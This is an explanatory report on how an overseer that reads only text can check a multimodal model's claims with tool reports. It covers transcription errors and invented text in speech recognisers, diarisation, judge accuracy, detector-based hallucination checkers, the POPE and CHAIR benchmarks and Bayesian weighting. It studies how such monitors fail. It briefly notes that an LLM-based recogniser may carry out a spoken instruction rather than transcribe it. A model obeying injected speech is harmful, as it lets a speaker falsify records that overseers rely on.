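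*Hearing Between the Lines* gives a text-only judge a similar package, called TRACE. TRACE leaves out sound events but adds the speaking rate, with and without pauses, and scores for accent and sound quality.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of a transcript is word error rate (WER). An evaluator lines up the tool's transcript with a human one and counts the words the tool substituted ($S$), deleted ($D$) and inserted ($I$), then divides by the number of words $N$ in the human transcript:

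$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose the caller said the ten words "well no I never agreed to that forty dollar charge". One recogniser outputs "no I never ever agreed to the forty dollars charge". It drops "well", adds "ever" and changes two words, so its WER is 4/10, or 40%, but it preserves the caller's denial. Another outputs "well no I agreed to that forty dollar charge". It drops only "never", so its WER is 10%, but the caller now seems to have agreed to the charge. WER weights every word equally, so an overseer can't tell from a low average whether the words that decide a claim are right.

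*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a public comparison that covered 86 speech recognisers by March 2026. The table compares the leaderboard's best results with those of Whisper large-v3, a widely used open recogniser from OpenAI. Whisper's audiobook, noise and Malaysian figures come from *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). The 1.2% figure is inferred from the lead over the nearest rival reported in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026). The test set-ups differ, so only large gaps are meaningful.

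| Speech | Whisper large-v3 | Best newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Clear audiobook readings | 3.5% | about 1.2% (Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR) |
| Short English clips of many kinds | 7.44% | 5.42% (Cohere Labs Transcribe) |
| Long English recordings | 11.2% | 7.32% (ElevenLabs Scribe v2) |
| Speech mixed with noise | 34.5% | no figure |
| Malaysian speech, often mixing languages | 31.8% | no figure |

Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation and fillers such as "uh" and "um" before scoring, because some recognisers leave them out on purpose. A recogniser can therefore rank first even if its transcripts omit every sign that the caller hesitated.

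### Text that nobody spoke

WER is undefined when nobody speaks, because it divides by $N$, which is then zero. Standard benchmarks therefore don't measure what a recogniser writes over hold music.

Whisper often writes text even when the sound offers little evidence for it. Its encoder converts sound into vectors, and its decoder writes text one token at a time. Zolkepli explains that when evidence is lacking, the decoder falls back on text that is likely in general.

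In *Careless Whisper*, the best-known study of the problem, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 clips through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. The clips, each about a sentence long, came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers hand-checked the clips whose two Whisper transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. They found invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4% of the total. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and it was higher in clips with a larger share of non-speech.

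Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained inventions, and the researchers judged 38% of them harmful. Some added violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes (19%). Others made up names, relationships or illnesses (13%), or imitated an authority such as a video presenter (8%). One speaker retelling Cinderella broke off after the dance with the prince, and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" The method probably undercounts inventions because it misses any that were identical in both runs.

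By December 2023, Whisper still invented text on only 12 of the 187 clips. Speech recognisers from five other companies invented nothing on any of them. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time, although they had picked the clips because Whisper failed on them, which made the test easier for the other recognisers.

Later work shows that the problem is wider. Every recogniser tested on *HALAS* (2026), a hand-annotated set of difficult clips, invented text, with rates ranging from 21.4% to 43.8% of clips. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer recognisers on files that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced words for 25.2% of the files and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%, though the paper was promoting a rival system. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports lower rates of invented text for recent models on ordinary benchmark speech, between about 0.01% and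 1.8%.

Much of the gap comes from differences in the audio. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which Whisper got stuck repeating itself or wrote words where a voice activity detector found no speech. Such clips made up 54.7% of AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube sound, and 0.41% of GigaSpeech, which keeps only the stretches with speech from podcasts and YouTube. Phone calls with pauses and hold music resemble AudioSet more than benchmark recordings do.

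The measured rate of invented text also depends on what counts as text. Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise, but it wrote something, even if only a full stop, for all of them. It wrote words for 97.0% of 600 music clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that an earlier study, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), got text from the same model on 40.3% of its non-speech inputs. Typical output included subtitle phrases, fillers and repeated acknowledgements. Acknowledgements are the worst of these for the compliance officer, because an invented "okay" after a question about a charge looks like consent.

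Reading a transcript closely is a poor way to catch invented text. A reader can guess that "orchestra violence" was "orchestra violins", but an invented sentence is usually fluent. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tested how well language models could flag invented text in Whisper transcripts, measured by F1, which is high only if a judge catches most inventions and raises few false alarms. The best set-up scored 58.7% when the model also had the correct transcript. The score fell to 32.8% when the model didn't have it, as an overseer wouldn't.

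A second tool, such as a voice activity detector, helps more. If the recogniser places "okay" at 4.2 seconds and the detector finds no speech there, the overseer has good reason to discard the word. Running the recogniser twice exposes invented text that changes between runs, but not stock phrases that recur. Filtering out a list of stock phrases removes many of those, but may also delete a real "thank you". Whisper's own software can also discard output when its estimated chance of speech is low, but Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program many companies use to run such models, doesn't offer that setting.

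Training a recogniser not to write words when there is no speech may make it miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio, wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3. But it also recovered only 41.1% of phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. To fix this, Zolkepli added recordings of people actually saying the commonly invented phrases. His best model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. An overseer choosing a recogniser needs both numbers, because a recogniser that never wrote anything would make no errors on non-speech audio but would miss all speech.

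Recognisers built on large language models make further kinds of error. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unrequested translation, large deletions, and carrying out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. The last is a problem for oversight because a speaker could in principle change the transcript by giving the recogniser instructions.

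### Who was speaking

Diarisation separates voices without naming them. *Sommelier* (2026) describes the usual measure, diarisation error rate, as the share of speaker time that a tool gets wrong, adding up speech it missed, speech it reported where there was none, and speech it gave to the wrong person:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{T_{\text{missed}} + T_{\text{false alarm}} + T_{\text{confused}}}{T_{\text{speech}}}$$

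In *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (2025), the open system DiariZen had an error rate of 7.0% on English and 19.1% on Spanish. The open version of pyannote, another common choice, had error rates of 11.5% and 27.3%. Much of the missed speech came from misjudging when someone started or stopped talking, which seldom matters to an overseer. *SDBench* (2025) reports that even the best systems perform very differently on different kinds of recordings.

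A tool can mislabel the speaker of a short answer with little effect on its average error rate. If a call contains 50 seconds of speech and the tool attributes the agent's 0.4-second "yes" to the caller, the error rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points, but the transcript shows the wrong person agreeing. Such mistakes are more likely when two people talk at once. A single-stream transcript has to put their words in some order, so an "mm-hm" that the agent murmured during the caller's objection can look like a reply to it.

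### Judges that read and judges that listen

A plain transcript also omits tone, most hesitation and background sounds. The obvious alternative to a judge that reads transcripts is one that processes the audio itself. Evaluations of speech models, which talk with users aloud, offer the most direct comparison because researchers have used both kinds of judge to grade these models.

Transcripts work well for judging what was said. VoiceBench, an early benchmark for voice assistants, grades transcripts alone. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), language models graded spoken-dialogue answers against written criteria, and their chance-corrected agreement with human graders ranged from 0.77 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), a judge graded answers to questions about recordings. Removing the recording's transcript lowered the judge's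 agreement with hand grading from 94% to 90%, a difference of about four of the 93 answers, even though the grading criteria never mentioned the transcript.

Delivery is harder to judge, and access to the audio helps less than one would expect. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o's audio version on pairs of recordings. With basic prompting, it picked the faster speaker 46.9% of the time and correctly judged whether two pronunciations matched 46.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. People scored 77.8% and 69.5%. Joining the recordings into one file and adding worked examples raised the model's accuracy on pronunciation to about the human level, but its accuracy on speaking rate never got above 63.7%. The correct answers for speaking rate came from dividing the number of speech sounds by the length of the clip, which a small program can do from a good transcript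 with timings. For measurable properties like this, a narrow tool's report may well be better evidence than a general model's impression.

Audio judges are better at ranking whole systems than at judging single recordings, because errors on individual recordings partly cancel out when averaged. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking of 13 speech systems had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking. Averaging doesn't help an overseer who has only one phone call to judge.

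Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, isolated tone by recording the same sentence with two different emotions and writing a fitting reply to each. A judge heard one recording and chose the reply that suited it. A judge with only the transcript would score 50% on average, because the words are identical. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of 11 audio models, scored 55.2%, and 65.3% when the prompt told it to attend to emotion. When asked to match both recordings to both replies, it scored 91.0%, so it could detect the difference in tone but often didn't use it when judging a single clip. In a test with longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when the user had become frustrated, it scored 51.6% when judging one conversation at a time, while human listeners scored 88–92%. Newer models may do better, but an overseer shouldn't assume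 that a judge with access to the audio has used the tone.

TRACE tests whether adding other tool reports to transcripts can make up for the missing audio. *Hearing Between the Lines* used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge with three inputs: the audio, the transcripts, and the transcripts with the other tool reports. The judge had to pick the better of two spoken replies, or rate both as good or both as bad.

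| Agreement with human ratings | Audio | Transcript only | Transcript and tool reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakBench, overall | 61.1% | 62.7% | 68.6% |
| SpeakBench, tone and delivery | 21.4% | 29.8% | 39.6% |
| S2S-Arena, overall | 47.5% | 45.9% | 57.0% |
| S2S-Arena, tone and delivery | 37.7% | 35.4% | 48.1% |

Judging from tool reports gave the best score in every row, but three of the four rows are weaker evidence than they look. Human raters found both replies bad overall in 181 of the 314 S2S-Arena pairs, so a judge that always answered "both bad" would score 57.6%, slightly above TRACE. On tone and delivery, the same constant answer would score 55% on S2S-Arena and 77% on SpeakBench. Part of TRACE's gain on S2S-Arena came from declaring a winner between two bad replies less often than the other judges did. It also found the real winner less often when there was one, 73.5% of the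 time against 84.1% for the transcript judge. The overall SpeakBench result is stronger evidence because most of those pairs had a winner. It suggests that tool reports add something to a transcript, and that they still convey tone worst.

### Why "calmly" is the weak word

The diariser labels a second voice, and the overseer infers that this is "the caller" in the overseen model's sentence because the first voice announced the charge. That inference is fairly safe in a call between two people, but much less safe if a colleague joins the call.

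Identifying "the charge" depends on the speech recogniser. The overseer can check that someone mentioned a charge just before the answer, but "forty" and "fourteen" sound alike, so the amount is worth checking with a second recogniser or against the bill.

"Agreed" is based on two words, "yes fine". The voice activity detector found speech at the time the recogniser gave for them, so the recogniser is unlikely to have produced them where nobody spoke. It could still have transcribed the words wrongly, and the speaker could have been sarcastic, but the overseer has a quotation with a time and a speaker label.

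"Calmly" has no such support. The transcript would be the same if the caller had snapped or sighed. The emotion classifier scored "neutral" highest, but a frightened or resigned person can also sound flat. A pitch of 205 Hz might be high or normal for this caller, and 0.7 seconds of speech gives little to compare it with. The 2.2-second pause before the answer could mean reluctance, or the caller may have been shutting the door. People also have trouble with such judgements. When Miller and colleagues checked their single sentences with listeners, individual scores ranged from 62% to 100%. The team had switched to synthetic voices because human actors often failed to make the intended emotion clear.

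The overseer could ask for the same measurements from an earlier stretch in which the caller was giving an address, and compare the two. Miller and colleagues' results suggest that comparing clips is more promising than judging one alone, although their models compared identical sentences. Otherwise, the overseer can accept only that the second speaker said "yes, fine" about two seconds after hearing the charge, and mark "calmly" as unsupported.

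## From a model's statement to a set of tool checks

An object detector cannot process a sentence such as "two people, both wearing helmets; a forklift with nobody near it; a sign reading EXIT B". Something, usually a language model, has to split the sentence into claims, choose a tool for each one, write the queries, run them, combine the results and return a verdict. Each step can lose information, and an overseer who reads only the verdict cannot tell what was lost.

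### Splitting the statement into claims

Each of the five claims in the warehouse description has to make sense alone, because a tool receives it without the others. In "a forklift with nobody near it", "it" has to become "the forklift". "Both" is harder to replace, because if there are actually three people, a checker that handles the claims separately may find two helmets and accept "both wear helmets" even if the third worker is bareheaded.

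*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 splits statements into claims by comparing its output on 300 samples with human-written claims. Coverage of the human claims was 0.96 for images, 0.92 for video and 0.89 for audio. Image descriptions in the benchmark contain 4.2 claims on average. If coverage means the share of human claims that GPT-4.1 also listed, its list would miss a claim for about one image description in six and about one audio description in three. The tools do not check a claim that is missing from the list, and the later steps cannot reveal that it is missing.

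Splitting a description into single claims is still worth doing. When Yang and colleagues had their system judge whole image descriptions instead, its macro-F1 score fell from 83.0 to 75.0. Macro-F1 averages how well a system identifies false claims and how well it identifies true ones, and has a maximum of 100.

Simpler splitters lose more of a sentence's meaning. *CutPaste&Find* (2025) avoids paid language models by using a small parser, which turns a sentence into objects with attributes ("helmet, yellow") and triplets ("person, wear, helmet"). The paper gives two examples where this format lost part of the meaning. For a sentence about trees without lights outside a strip mall, the system confirmed the trees and the mall but ignored "without lights". For one about two women playing table tennis against each other, it checked only that women were playing table tennis. The system would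 probably also mishandle "a forklift with nobody near it", because the phrase has no natural triplet.

Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification (SSAV), a method by Ren and colleagues, extracts even less. It looks for object names from a fixed vocabulary and checks only whether each object exists. With the 80 COCO categories as its vocabulary, it would reduce the warehouse description to one claim, that there is a person. A user can supply a longer vocabulary, but SSAV would still drop the count, the nearness and the wording of the sign.

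### Choosing tools and writing queries

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a system called UNIHD that combines these two steps. A multimodal model (GPT-4V or Gemini) reads the list of claims and, for each of four tools, writes either a query or "none". For the warehouse, its queries might be:

- **Object detector (Grounding DINO):** "person", "helmet", "forklift"
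- **Attribute questions (GPT-4V or Gemini again):** "What is the person wearing?"
- **Text reader (MAERec):** "What does the sign say?"
- **Web search:** none, because no claim depends on outside facts

UNIHD then runs the tools in parallel. Its prompts exclude things that tools handle badly. The object prompt excludes scenes, sky, ground and places. The attribute prompt excludes anything that needs complex reasoning and any part of a claim hedged with "maybe" or "likely". In one worked example, "The overall atmosphere is very pleasant" gets no question.

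These exclusions are sensible, but they remove some of what a safety officer needs. The attribute prompt also asks for simple questions about one object at a time. "Nobody is near the forklift" relates every person to the forklift, so the model may write no question about it, and the detector would receive only the nouns. An overseer can avoid this by searching for what would make the claim false, in this case a person near the forklift. This involves running the detector for "person" across the whole image and measuring the gap between each box and the forklift.

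The wording of a question can also give away the expected answer. A question-answering model asked "Are there two people?" may simply agree. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023), an early system that corrects image descriptions, has a language model ask whether an object is present and how many there are, without mentioning the claimed number.

### Turning tool output into text

A text-only overseer needs the tool output in words, but converting it can discard the most useful evidence. Yin and colleagues convert detections into two kinds of sentence, "There are {counts} {name}" and "There is no {name}". With the cut-off at 0.5, the first kind would omit the possible third person in the warehouse. The second would read "There is no ladder" whether the best ladder candidate scored 0.02 or 0.49.

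*CutPaste&Find* partly protects against detector misses. When the detector finds no box for an object, the system asks BLIP-2, an older question-answering model, whether the object is in the image, and uses the probability of "yes" as the object's score. This score keeps some of the uncertainty that a plain yes or no would hide. In one example, BLIP-2 gave a probability of 0.0 for a dining table that Woodpecker had reported in the picture.

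The second check runs only when the detector finds nothing, so it can recover an object the detector missed but cannot correct a false detection. If the detector mistakes a coat for a person, the system never uses BLIP-2 to check whether a person is there. An overseer who worries more about false confirmations than misses should instead send each detected object to a second tool.

*CutPaste&Find* also compares crops of the image with reference pictures of the same kind of object. The raw similarity scores were hard to interpret. For example, a genuine wooden medicine cabinet scored only 0.558. The system therefore divides each score by the highest similarity between any two reference pictures. An overseer who received "similarity 0.56" would also struggle to interpret it without knowing what a true match usually scores.

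### Combining the reports

Woodpecker gives the tool sentences and the original description to GPT-3.5-turbo, which reads only text, to rewrite the description. UNIHD gives GPT-4V or Gemini the claims, the tool reports and the image itself. Adding the tools to GPT-4V, which already had the image, raised macro-F1 from 79.1 to 81.6 on claims about existing images and from 80.7 to 85.8 on generated images. The tools helped most with text in the image and outside facts, and hardly at all with attributes, where the judge itself served as the tool. The experiments used claims prepared in advance, so they didn't test UNIHD's claim splitting.

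Chen, Wang and colleagues show two ways this step can fail. GPT-4V accepted wrong evidence from a tool in one case, and kept its initial answer despite correct evidence in the other. A text-only overseer may also start with an answer in mind, based on what warehouses usually contain rather than on seeing the image.

Fixed rules for combining evidence can be just as harmful. UNIHD's instructions count a claim as a hallucination if it differs from the text reader's output by even a single letter. In the warehouse, if the reader returned "EXIT 8" for a sign marked "EXIT B", the system would reject a true claim. The rule works only if the text reader makes fewer spelling mistakes than the overseen model.

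OmniHallu uses more tools for each claim. A detector, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, checks claims about objects. Three multimodal models (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL2.5-78B and GPT-4.1) separately judge claims about attributes, relations and events, and the system counts their votes. GPT-5.2 then receives the vote count and each model's judgement, evidence and confidence, and it labels the claim and explains the label. OmniHallu scored 83.0 on image descriptions, while UNIHD with GPT-4.1 scored 78.9 on the same benchmark.

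That lead depended entirely on the final model. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.1, the score dropped to 78.4, slightly below UNIHD's. For sound descriptions, it dropped from 74.1 to 67.6, only 1.3 points above the best single audio model checking claims by itself. The better model got much more out of the same kind of reports, and the difference was largest where the tools were weakest. This is encouraging for capable text-only overseers, but it is also a reason not to give the job to a small, cheap model.

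### Returning a verdict

None of these systems can return "cannot be checked" as a final verdict. UNIHD labels every claim as hallucinatory or not, even when all four tools received "none". OmniHallu has an optional small model, trained to handle the easy claims, that can abstain, but the claim then goes to the full set of experts and still gets a label. Yang and colleagues also dropped about 24% of their initial samples because the annotators disagreed, which probably removed many cases where "cannot be checked" was the right answer.

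An overseer who cannot look at the picture needs that third verdict. A simple rule is to accept a claim only if a tool supported it and could have contradicted it, and to mark it "cannot be checked" if no available tool could have contradicted it. The table shows this rule applied to the boxes and the sign reading from the warehouse photograph.

| Claim | Tool reports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There are two people | Two boxes above the cut-off and a third at 0.34 | Undecided until a region query covers the third box |
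| Both wear helmets | One helmet box at the top of each of the two clear person boxes | Supported for those two people |
| There is a forklift | One box at 0.88 | Supported |
| Nobody is near the forklift | The nearest clear person is 140 pixels away; the 0.34 box overlaps the forklift's box | Cannot be checked from boxes alone |
| A sign reads EXIT B | "EXIT 8" at 0.71 | Undecided until a second text reader has processed the sign |

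Two claims depend on the same low-confidence box, which is easy to miss when each claim has its own line. If a region query finds a person there, the count is wrong and the claim about the forklift becomes doubtful, though not certainly false, since boxes don't show depth. A system that runs its tools once and then decides can't run this follow-up query.

### What POPE and CHAIR measure

Two tests account for most of the published results on checking objects. POPE asks a model "Is there a ⟨object⟩ in the image?" about 500 COCO photographs. As Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, describe it, each photograph gets three questions about objects that COCO's annotators marked as present and three about objects they did not mark. The absent objects come from one of three sources:

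- **Random:** any unmarked objects
- **Popular:** unmarked objects that are the most common in the dataset
- **Adversarial:** unmarked objects that most often appear alongside the marked ones, such as a knife when there is a fork

Each version has 3,000 questions, and half of the correct answers are "yes", so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The adversarial version is the most relevant to overseers, because a plausible invention is harder to catch than an absurd one.

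POPE's answers contain many errors. Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel every photograph and found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. One object labelled as broccoli was parsley, and one labelled as an umbrella was a kite on somebody's shoulder. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous, often because the original annotators had overlooked a person in the background. With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 by F1 dropped to tenth. Differences of a point or two between systems on POPE therefore mean little. The errors also penalise a checker that correctly answers that the parsley photograph contains no broccoli.

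CHAIR tests free descriptions. It picks out the object words in a model's caption and compares them with the objects known to be in the photograph. It has two versions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

The "s" in $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ stands for "sentence", but Ren and colleagues appear to count whole captions, because all the values they report for their three models, with and without SSAV, correspond to a whole number of captions out of 500. Lower is better in both versions of CHAIR. A model can lower its score by saying less, so evaluators also report recall, the share of real objects that the captions mention. Neither POPE nor CHAIR tests counts, colours, positions or text, so a caption that says "two people" when there are three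 passes CHAIR.

### How much checking helps on POPE

Yin and colleagues tested Woodpecker on a 50-image sample of POPE, with 300 questions for each version. The table shows the adversarial results. Recall is the share of objects in the image for which the answer was "yes".

| Overseen model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73.3% | 80.7% | 84.7% | 77.3% |
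| MiniGPT-4 | 55.0% | 82.3% | 41.3% | 80.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 56.3% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 79.3% |
| Otter | 66.7% | 83.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% |

The four models began up to 18 points apart and finished within 2.3 points of one another, probably because GPT-3.5-turbo mostly adopted the detector's answers, which brought the final accuracy close to the detector's own. This helps a lot when the overseen model is weak but may do harm when it is strong. In Neuhaus and Hein's tests, a newer model, Ovis2-8B, scored 88.6% on the full adversarial version with the original labels and no tools. An overseer who let Woodpecker's detector overrule that model would probably make its answers worse. A better detector would raise the accuracy this method can reach, but the overseer would still need a way to tell whether to believe the detector or the model.

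*CutPaste&Find* reports 94.7% accuracy on a 50-image sample of POPE's adversarial set and 81.3% on the full set. Chance alone would not normally produce a gap this large with a sample of 300 questions, and the paper doesn't explain it, so the full-set result is safer to quote. The system turns every POPE question into a claim that the object is present, so both figures measure the tools' own accuracy rather than any improvement in another model's answers.

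Relations between objects are harder to check. On R-Bench, a set of yes-or-no questions about such relations, *CutPaste&Find* scored 79.0% on questions about whole images, while Woodpecker scored 55.0%, close to guessing. Woodpecker ran with GPT-4o in this comparison, so a weak language model is unlikely to explain its low score.

### Agreement between four phrasings

SSAV addresses detectors' sensitivity to the wording of a query. For each object $c$, Ren and colleagues send a detector called OWL-ViT four queries: "$c$", "a photo of $c$", "an image containing $c$" and "$c$ in the scene". If the object is there, all four queries should score fairly well and lead to the same place in the image. A false match is more likely to depend on one wording or to change location from one query to the next.

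The first part of the evidence is the average of the best score from each query:

$$S_{\text{sem}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} s_j^{(1)}$$

Here $s_j^{(1)}$ is the score of the top box for query $j$. The second part measures whether the four top boxes agree. SSAV links two boxes if their intersection over union is at least 0.5, takes the largest linked group $C$, and computes

$$S_{\text{spa}} = \rho \times u \times \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} d_j$$

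The share of the four queries whose boxes belong to the group is $\rho$. The average overlap between the boxes in the group is $u$, which SSAV sets to ¼ if the group has only one box. The last term, $d_j$, compares a query's top box with its runner-up. It is 0.5 when their scores are equal and approaches 1 when the top box is far ahead. The final score is the geometric mean of the two parts:

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{sem}} \times S_{\text{spa}}}$$

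A geometric mean stays low if either part is low. Suppose four queries for an absent fire extinguisher score 0.50 on average, but each leads to a different corner of the warehouse. With $d = 0.6$, $S_{\text{spa}}$ is ¼ × ¼ × 0.6, or about 0.04. The final score is then 0.14, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary average.

In the warehouse, the method can give weaker support to the claim that there is a person because there are two people. Suppose the queries for "forklift" average 0.80, the boxes overlap by 0.95, and the runner-up scores 0.10. The final score is 0.86. Now suppose the queries for "person" also average 0.80, but a second worker scores 0.77. The top box is barely ahead, so the final score falls to 0.64 even if all four queries lead to the same worker. If two queries lead to each worker, it falls to 0.45. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that repeated objects can send the queries to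 different real instances and leave the solution to future work.

SSAV uses the final score in two ways. For captions, it deletes the mention of any object whose score is below a threshold. For yes-or-no questions, it adjusts the overseen model's own preference:

$$m = (\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}) + \lambda\,(S - \tau)$$

The two $\ell$ terms are the internal scores, called logits, that the overseen model gives to "yes" and "no". The threshold $\tau$ separates strong evidence from weak, and $\lambda$ sets the detector's weight. The answer is "yes" if $m$ is zero or more.

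The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023. The POPE figures are averages over three collections of images.

| Test | Without SSAV | With SSAV |
|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, random | 90.33% | 88.54% |
| POPE accuracy, popular | 84.76% | 86.57% |
| POPE accuracy, adversarial | 79.91% | 83.08% |
| $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ (captions with a hallucinated object) | 49.40% | 32.80% |
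| $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ (hallucinated object mentions) | 13.82% | 8.22% |

Accuracy rose by 1.81 points on the popular version and 3.17 on the adversarial one. Weaker models gained more, with adversarial accuracy rising by 13.0 points for mPLUG-Owl2 and 12.4 for MiniGPT-4, much as it had with Woodpecker. Giving the detector more weight helped only up to a point. In one adversarial test, a weight of $\lambda = 2$ corrected 240 answers and made 109 correct ones wrong. At $\lambda = 5$ the net gain was smaller, and recall had dropped from 84.9% to 72.1%.

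Part of the CHAIR improvement comes from mentioning fewer objects. When Ren and colleagues deleted the same number of object mentions at random, $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ still fell from 49.4% to 43.4%. About 6 of the 16.6 points therefore require no detector, and the other 10.6 come from choosing which mentions to delete. SSAV rejected 464 mentions, but only 373 of the mentions that the researchers could classify were hallucinated, so it must have removed dozens of true ones, leaving real objects out of the description a blind reader receives.

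Checking whether the boxes agree helps less than its prominence in the design suggests. Averaging the four scores without comparing boxes lowers $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ to 33.0%, almost the same as the full method's 32.8%. On one adversarial POPE set, accuracy was 77.7% with no detector, 80.2% with a single plain query and 82.0% with all of SSAV, so the single query accounted for more than half of the gain. Even with the extra queries, checking all the objects in a caption took only about 0.4 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, compared with 2.4 seconds to write the caption.

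### Which results apply to an overseer who reads only text

We can learn little about a text-only overseer from a published score if the component that weighed the evidence also had the image or needed numbers from inside the overseen model.

| System | What weighs the evidence | Does it get the image? | Does it need the overseen model's internal scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | GPT-3.5-turbo | No | No |
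| UNIHD | GPT-4V or Gemini | Yes | No |
| CutPaste&Find | A formula applied to tool scores | No, but it needs BLIP-2's probability of "yes" | No |
| OmniHallu | GPT-5.2 | The paper lists only expert reports and claims as its inputs | No |
| SSAV, yes-or-no questions | A formula | No | Yes |
| SSAV, captions | A threshold on detector scores | No | No |

UNIHD's results don't transfer directly to an overseer who can't see images, because GPT-4V could notice a bad tool report by looking at the picture. SSAV's POPE results don't transfer to an overseer who has only the overseen model's words, since a written "yes" doesn't show how close the model came to "no". Its CHAIR results do transfer, because the same filter works on any finished caption as long as the detector gets the original image. But those results cover only whether objects exist, and only in captions by three older models.

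Woodpecker is the closest match in design, but its language model and most of its tools are old. OmniHallu is the closest recent match, and a text-only overseer could take over GPT-5.2's role. For claims about anything except objects, however, the overseer would read other multimodal models' opinions, which are harder to question than a box with coordinates. Three of the four models that wrote the benchmark's image descriptions also served as the three experts, so when one of them wrote a description, it also cast one of the votes on its own claims about attributes, relations and events.

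## How much one tool report should change the overseer's mind

Suppose the overseen model says a warehouse photograph shows a forklift, but a detector finds none. Whether the overseer should reject the claim depends on how often the model is right, how often the detector misses real objects, and how often it reports objects that aren't there. Bayes' rule combines these three rates into a probability that the claim is true.

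### Bayes' rule for a tool report

Let $T$ mean that the claim is true, $F$ that it is false, and $r$ the tool's report. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(T\mid r)=\frac{P(r\mid T)\,P(T)}{P(r)}$$

The same formula with $F$ in place of $T$ gives the probability that the claim is false. Dividing one by the other cancels $P(r)$:

$$\frac{P(T\mid r)}{P(F\mid r)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(r\mid T)}{P(r\mid F)}$$

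The left side is the odds that the claim is true given the report, and $P(T)/P(F)$ is the odds before the report. A probability of 90% corresponds to odds of 9. The last term is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times as probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The report supports the claim if this ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1.

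For a claim that an object is present, let $h$ be the share of present objects that the tool finds and $f$ the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirms. Then

$$LR_{\text{found}}=\frac{h}{f}\qquad LR_{\text{not found}}=\frac{1-h}{1-f}$$

Suppose 90% of the model's claims are true, and the tool finds 85% of objects that are present but wrongly confirms 10% of those that are absent. A "found" report has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.10, or 8.5, which raises the odds that the claim is true from 9:1 to 76.5:1 and the probability from 90% to 98.7%. A "not found" report has a ratio of 0.15/0.90, or one sixth, which lowers the odds to 1.5:1 and the probability to 60%. The table shows the same result for 1,000 claims.

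| | Tool finds the object | Tool doesn't find it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| Claim is false | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Share of claims that are true | 98.7% | 60% | 90% |

People find counts like these easier to use than odds, at least for a single report. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) reports a study in which 329 medical and psychology students were given a similar problem about a virus test. With counts, 36.2% got the right answer, compared with 21.6% with odds and likelihood ratios. For two positive tests in a row, 4.9% got it right with counts and 10.6% with odds. The most common error with counts was to give the test's detection rate as the answer, which here would mean believing a "found" claim with 85% confidence. Since most students failed in both formats,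 a checking program should do the calculation itself and show the overseer the numbers it used.

### A failed search against an accurate model

The 60% is surprising because a tool that finds 85% of objects sounds reliable. But an accurate model makes few false claims, so even a modest miss rate produces more failed searches for real objects (135) than for invented ones (90). With the same tool, the result depends heavily on the model's accuracy:

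| Model's claims that are true | After "found" | After "not found" |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| 90% | 98.7% | 60.0% |
| 75.6% | 96.3% | 34.1% |
| 50% | 89.5% | 14.3% |

The 75.6% comes from LLaVA-1.5's captions, in which 1,158 of the 1,531 object claims that Ren and colleagues could classify were true. At that accuracy, a failed search makes a claim more likely false than true. If a model is right more than about 86% of the time, its claim is still probably true after a failed search. This helps explain why letting a detector overrule the model improves weak models so much and can harm strong ones.

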